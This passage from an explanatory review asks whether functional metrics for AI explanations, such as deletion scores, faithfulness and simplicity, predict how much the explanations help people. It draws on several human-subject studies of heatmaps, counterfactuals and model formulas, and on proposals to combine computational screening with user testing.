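| Values from cases with chosen model outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

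Of the eight versions, the one with the best deletion score was the least clear, and the one with the best insertion score was the second least clear. In an analysis of individual cases, no functional metric was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

No version significantly changed accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. If participants were right 80% of the time without explanations, the result in the third row would be compatible with accuracy of about 77% to 87% with them, so the study does not rule out a worthwhile improvement.

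### Changing only the correctness

The clearest support for a link between good scores and help to people comes from *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, an experiment with 200 participants and a simulated AI. The AI sorted curves into two classes according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Random bumps of similar size hid this stretch, so participants needed the explanation, a heatmap, to find it. The researchers made the heatmap less correct by shifting it sideways, without otherwise changing its appearance. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers on 20 more, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

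| Overlap of heatmap and true stretch | Average accuracy | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants shown heatmaps with 70% or 55% overlap did significantly worse than those shown perfect heatmaps, while the comparison between 85% overlap and perfect heatmaps was inconclusive. The paper interprets this as a threshold below which further errors make little difference. But the 70% group already scored within 4.4 points of guessing and had little room to drop, so a steady decline would have produced a similar pattern.

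Even among the 51 participants whose heatmaps were perfectly correct, only 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers, and only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern. Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none.

### New tasks, data and users

Even where explanations help, the best method for one task may not be the best for another. The table shows Colin and colleagues' measure of usefulness, which compares participants' accuracy with that of people who trained without explanations. A value of 1 means the explanations gave no benefit.

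| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves of two plant families | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Map that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The model in the wolf task relied on backgrounds such as snow, and a coarse heatmap is enough to show this immediately. The plain gradient was among the least useful explanations in that task, although it was among the most useful in the leaf task. No method gave a significant benefit in the fox task.

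Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where a model finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. If a heatmap highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still has to work out which feature of the ears matters. Across the tasks, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A deletion score cannot reflect this difficulty because it does not depend on what a person can see in the highlighted region.

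Results for counterfactual examples are similarly unstable. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, 167 participants rated 85 examples about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all examples, only one of seven metrics correlated significantly with the overall rating, at 0.31. That metric measures how much closer an example is to its new class than to any other. Diversity, which here means how unrelated the changed features are, correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. No metric correlated significantly with ratings for heart disease. Statistical models that combined several metrics usually predicted ratings less accurately than the average rating did.

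The study had only 25 or 30 examples per dataset, enough to detect large correlations reliably but not moderate ones. The direction of the correlations is also uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and the published averages appear to use that scale. If the correlations do too, a positive one means that people liked examples with higher metric scores less. Either way, the sign of the correlation changes between datasets.

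### Whether people understand shorter explanations better

Simplicity metrics depend most obviously on the reader. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were identical in every version.

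Participants who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best, as a simplicity metric would suggest. But they did not follow the model's good predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without a formula. In the first experiment, people who saw a formula, short or long, were also worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced unusual apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. When the researchers pointed out the unusual features in a later experiment, this disadvantage almost disappeared, which suggests that the formula had distracted participants. A short explanation can help people predict a model's output without helping them decide when to overrule it.

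The content of an explanation may matter as much as its length. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to apply rules about the food or medicine that suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms recurred. New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, for both food and medicine. A bank could shorten its rules by defining "secure applicant" once and using the term throughout. The rules would then score better on a count of conditions, but that score might not reflect the effort of learning the new term.

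### When developers optimize the score

Optimizing a metric that correlates only weakly with human benefit is likely to increase that benefit only slightly. If the relationship is linear and the correlation is 0.3, explanations that score two standard deviations above the mean on the metric will average only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in benefit. This estimate assumes that the new explanations resemble those used to measure the correlation. Hsia and colleagues inflated comprehensiveness scores without changing the explanations, so the higher scores could not have reflected any added benefit to readers.

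Extremal perturbation, one of the heatmap methods in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, searches for the region of a given size that keeps the network's confidence highest. This is close to optimizing sufficiency, a standard metric. On a mix of ordinary and deliberately altered ImageNet pictures, participants who saw its heatmaps were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 72.4% for those who saw only the label and the confidence. On dog breeds, participants who saw the heatmaps did significantly worse, at 56.7% compared with 61.7%.

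The drop may be unrelated to optimization, since this method differs from the others in several ways. A proper test would optimize explanations for a metric to different degrees and measure people's performance at each level. None of these human studies did this.

### Replace the metrics or keep requiring faithfulness

Because the correlations are weak, some researchers would judge explanations by what people can do with them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues would keep functional metrics for debugging but not as a substitute for user studies. Colin and colleagues estimate that their test costs about $50 per method and task with online participants, which weakens the usual objection that user studies are too expensive. Studies with experts would cost more.

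Asking people which explanation they like is not enough to show whether it helps them. Stefanowski describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of animal pictures. ProtoPNet came first with 1,045 points, followed by ACE, a concept method, with 763 and RISE with 643. Respondents' choices were linked to the features they expected to matter, such as a tiger's stripes, so the survey largely measured plausibility. RISE came last, although it had the best correctness score in Hesse and colleagues' test on artificial birds, which used different networks and pictures. Stefanowski argues for carefully piloted studies instead of simple satisfaction questionnaires.

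The other response is that an explanation must be faithful whether or not it improves anyone's performance. Jacovi and Goldberg's judge, who believes a persuasive but false account of a risk score, is worse off than a judge given no account. Sokol and Vogt (2024) similarly warn in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that explanations can convince people that they understand a system when they do not. In the experiment with curves, 37% of participants with the least correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their group did barely better than guessing. The same paper cites research in which wrong explanations increased trust, and a study of architectural styles in which they impaired people's later performance without the AI.

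This is a good reason to require faithfulness, but it does not justify any particular metric. Anyone who relies on deletion scores still has to show that they measure faithfulness, and a weak correlation with human performance is not evidence either way. Faithfulness also does not prevent misplaced confidence. All eight versions in the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues were Shapley values, each closely matching its own definition, and several made participants more confident without a detectable gain in accuracy.

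### Screening first, then testing people

Several proposals use both kinds of evidence. Sokol and Vogt would test the explanation algorithm mainly by computation, the presentation of its explanations with users, and then the whole system in its intended setting. They suggest that developers could skip some steps. For example, a new counterfactual method would need only computational tests, because people have already tested counterfactual explanations thoroughly. The changes of sign between mushrooms and obesity make this shortcut risky, since reactions to one set of counterfactual examples may not carry over to another.

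*Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports the recommendations of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The seminar recommended that researchers first check fidelity and stability, then choose human measures to suit the use. For an audit, the priorities include the auditor's actual understanding and coverage of many cases. For improving a model, the test is whether experts improve it more with explanations than without them.

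In their example of decision support, a nurse must choose which patient gets the only free intensive-care bed. The nurse first chooses alone, then sees an AI's ranking and makes a final choice. One group sees only the ranking, while two others also see different kinds of explanation. The AI is right in 80% of cases, and the researchers report results separately for its right and wrong recommendations.

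Reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations matters because average accuracy can hide harm. Suppose that an AI's recommendations are right 80% of the time and that people can only accept or reject each one. Without explanations, they accept 70% of the right recommendations and reject half of the wrong ones, so their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 66%. Persuasive explanations that made them accept every recommendation would raise their accuracy to 80%, but they would no longer catch any of the AI's mistakes.

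The initial screening could also reject good explanations. Stumpf and colleagues expect similar inputs with the same output to have similar explanations, but a correct explanation may have to change even when the output stays the same, as with the loan applicant who loses her salary. In Colin and colleagues' experiments, keeping only the methods with the best deletion scores could have removed some of the most useful heatmaps. It is safer to reject only explanations with a demonstrated fault, such as not depending on the model, and to let people test the rest.
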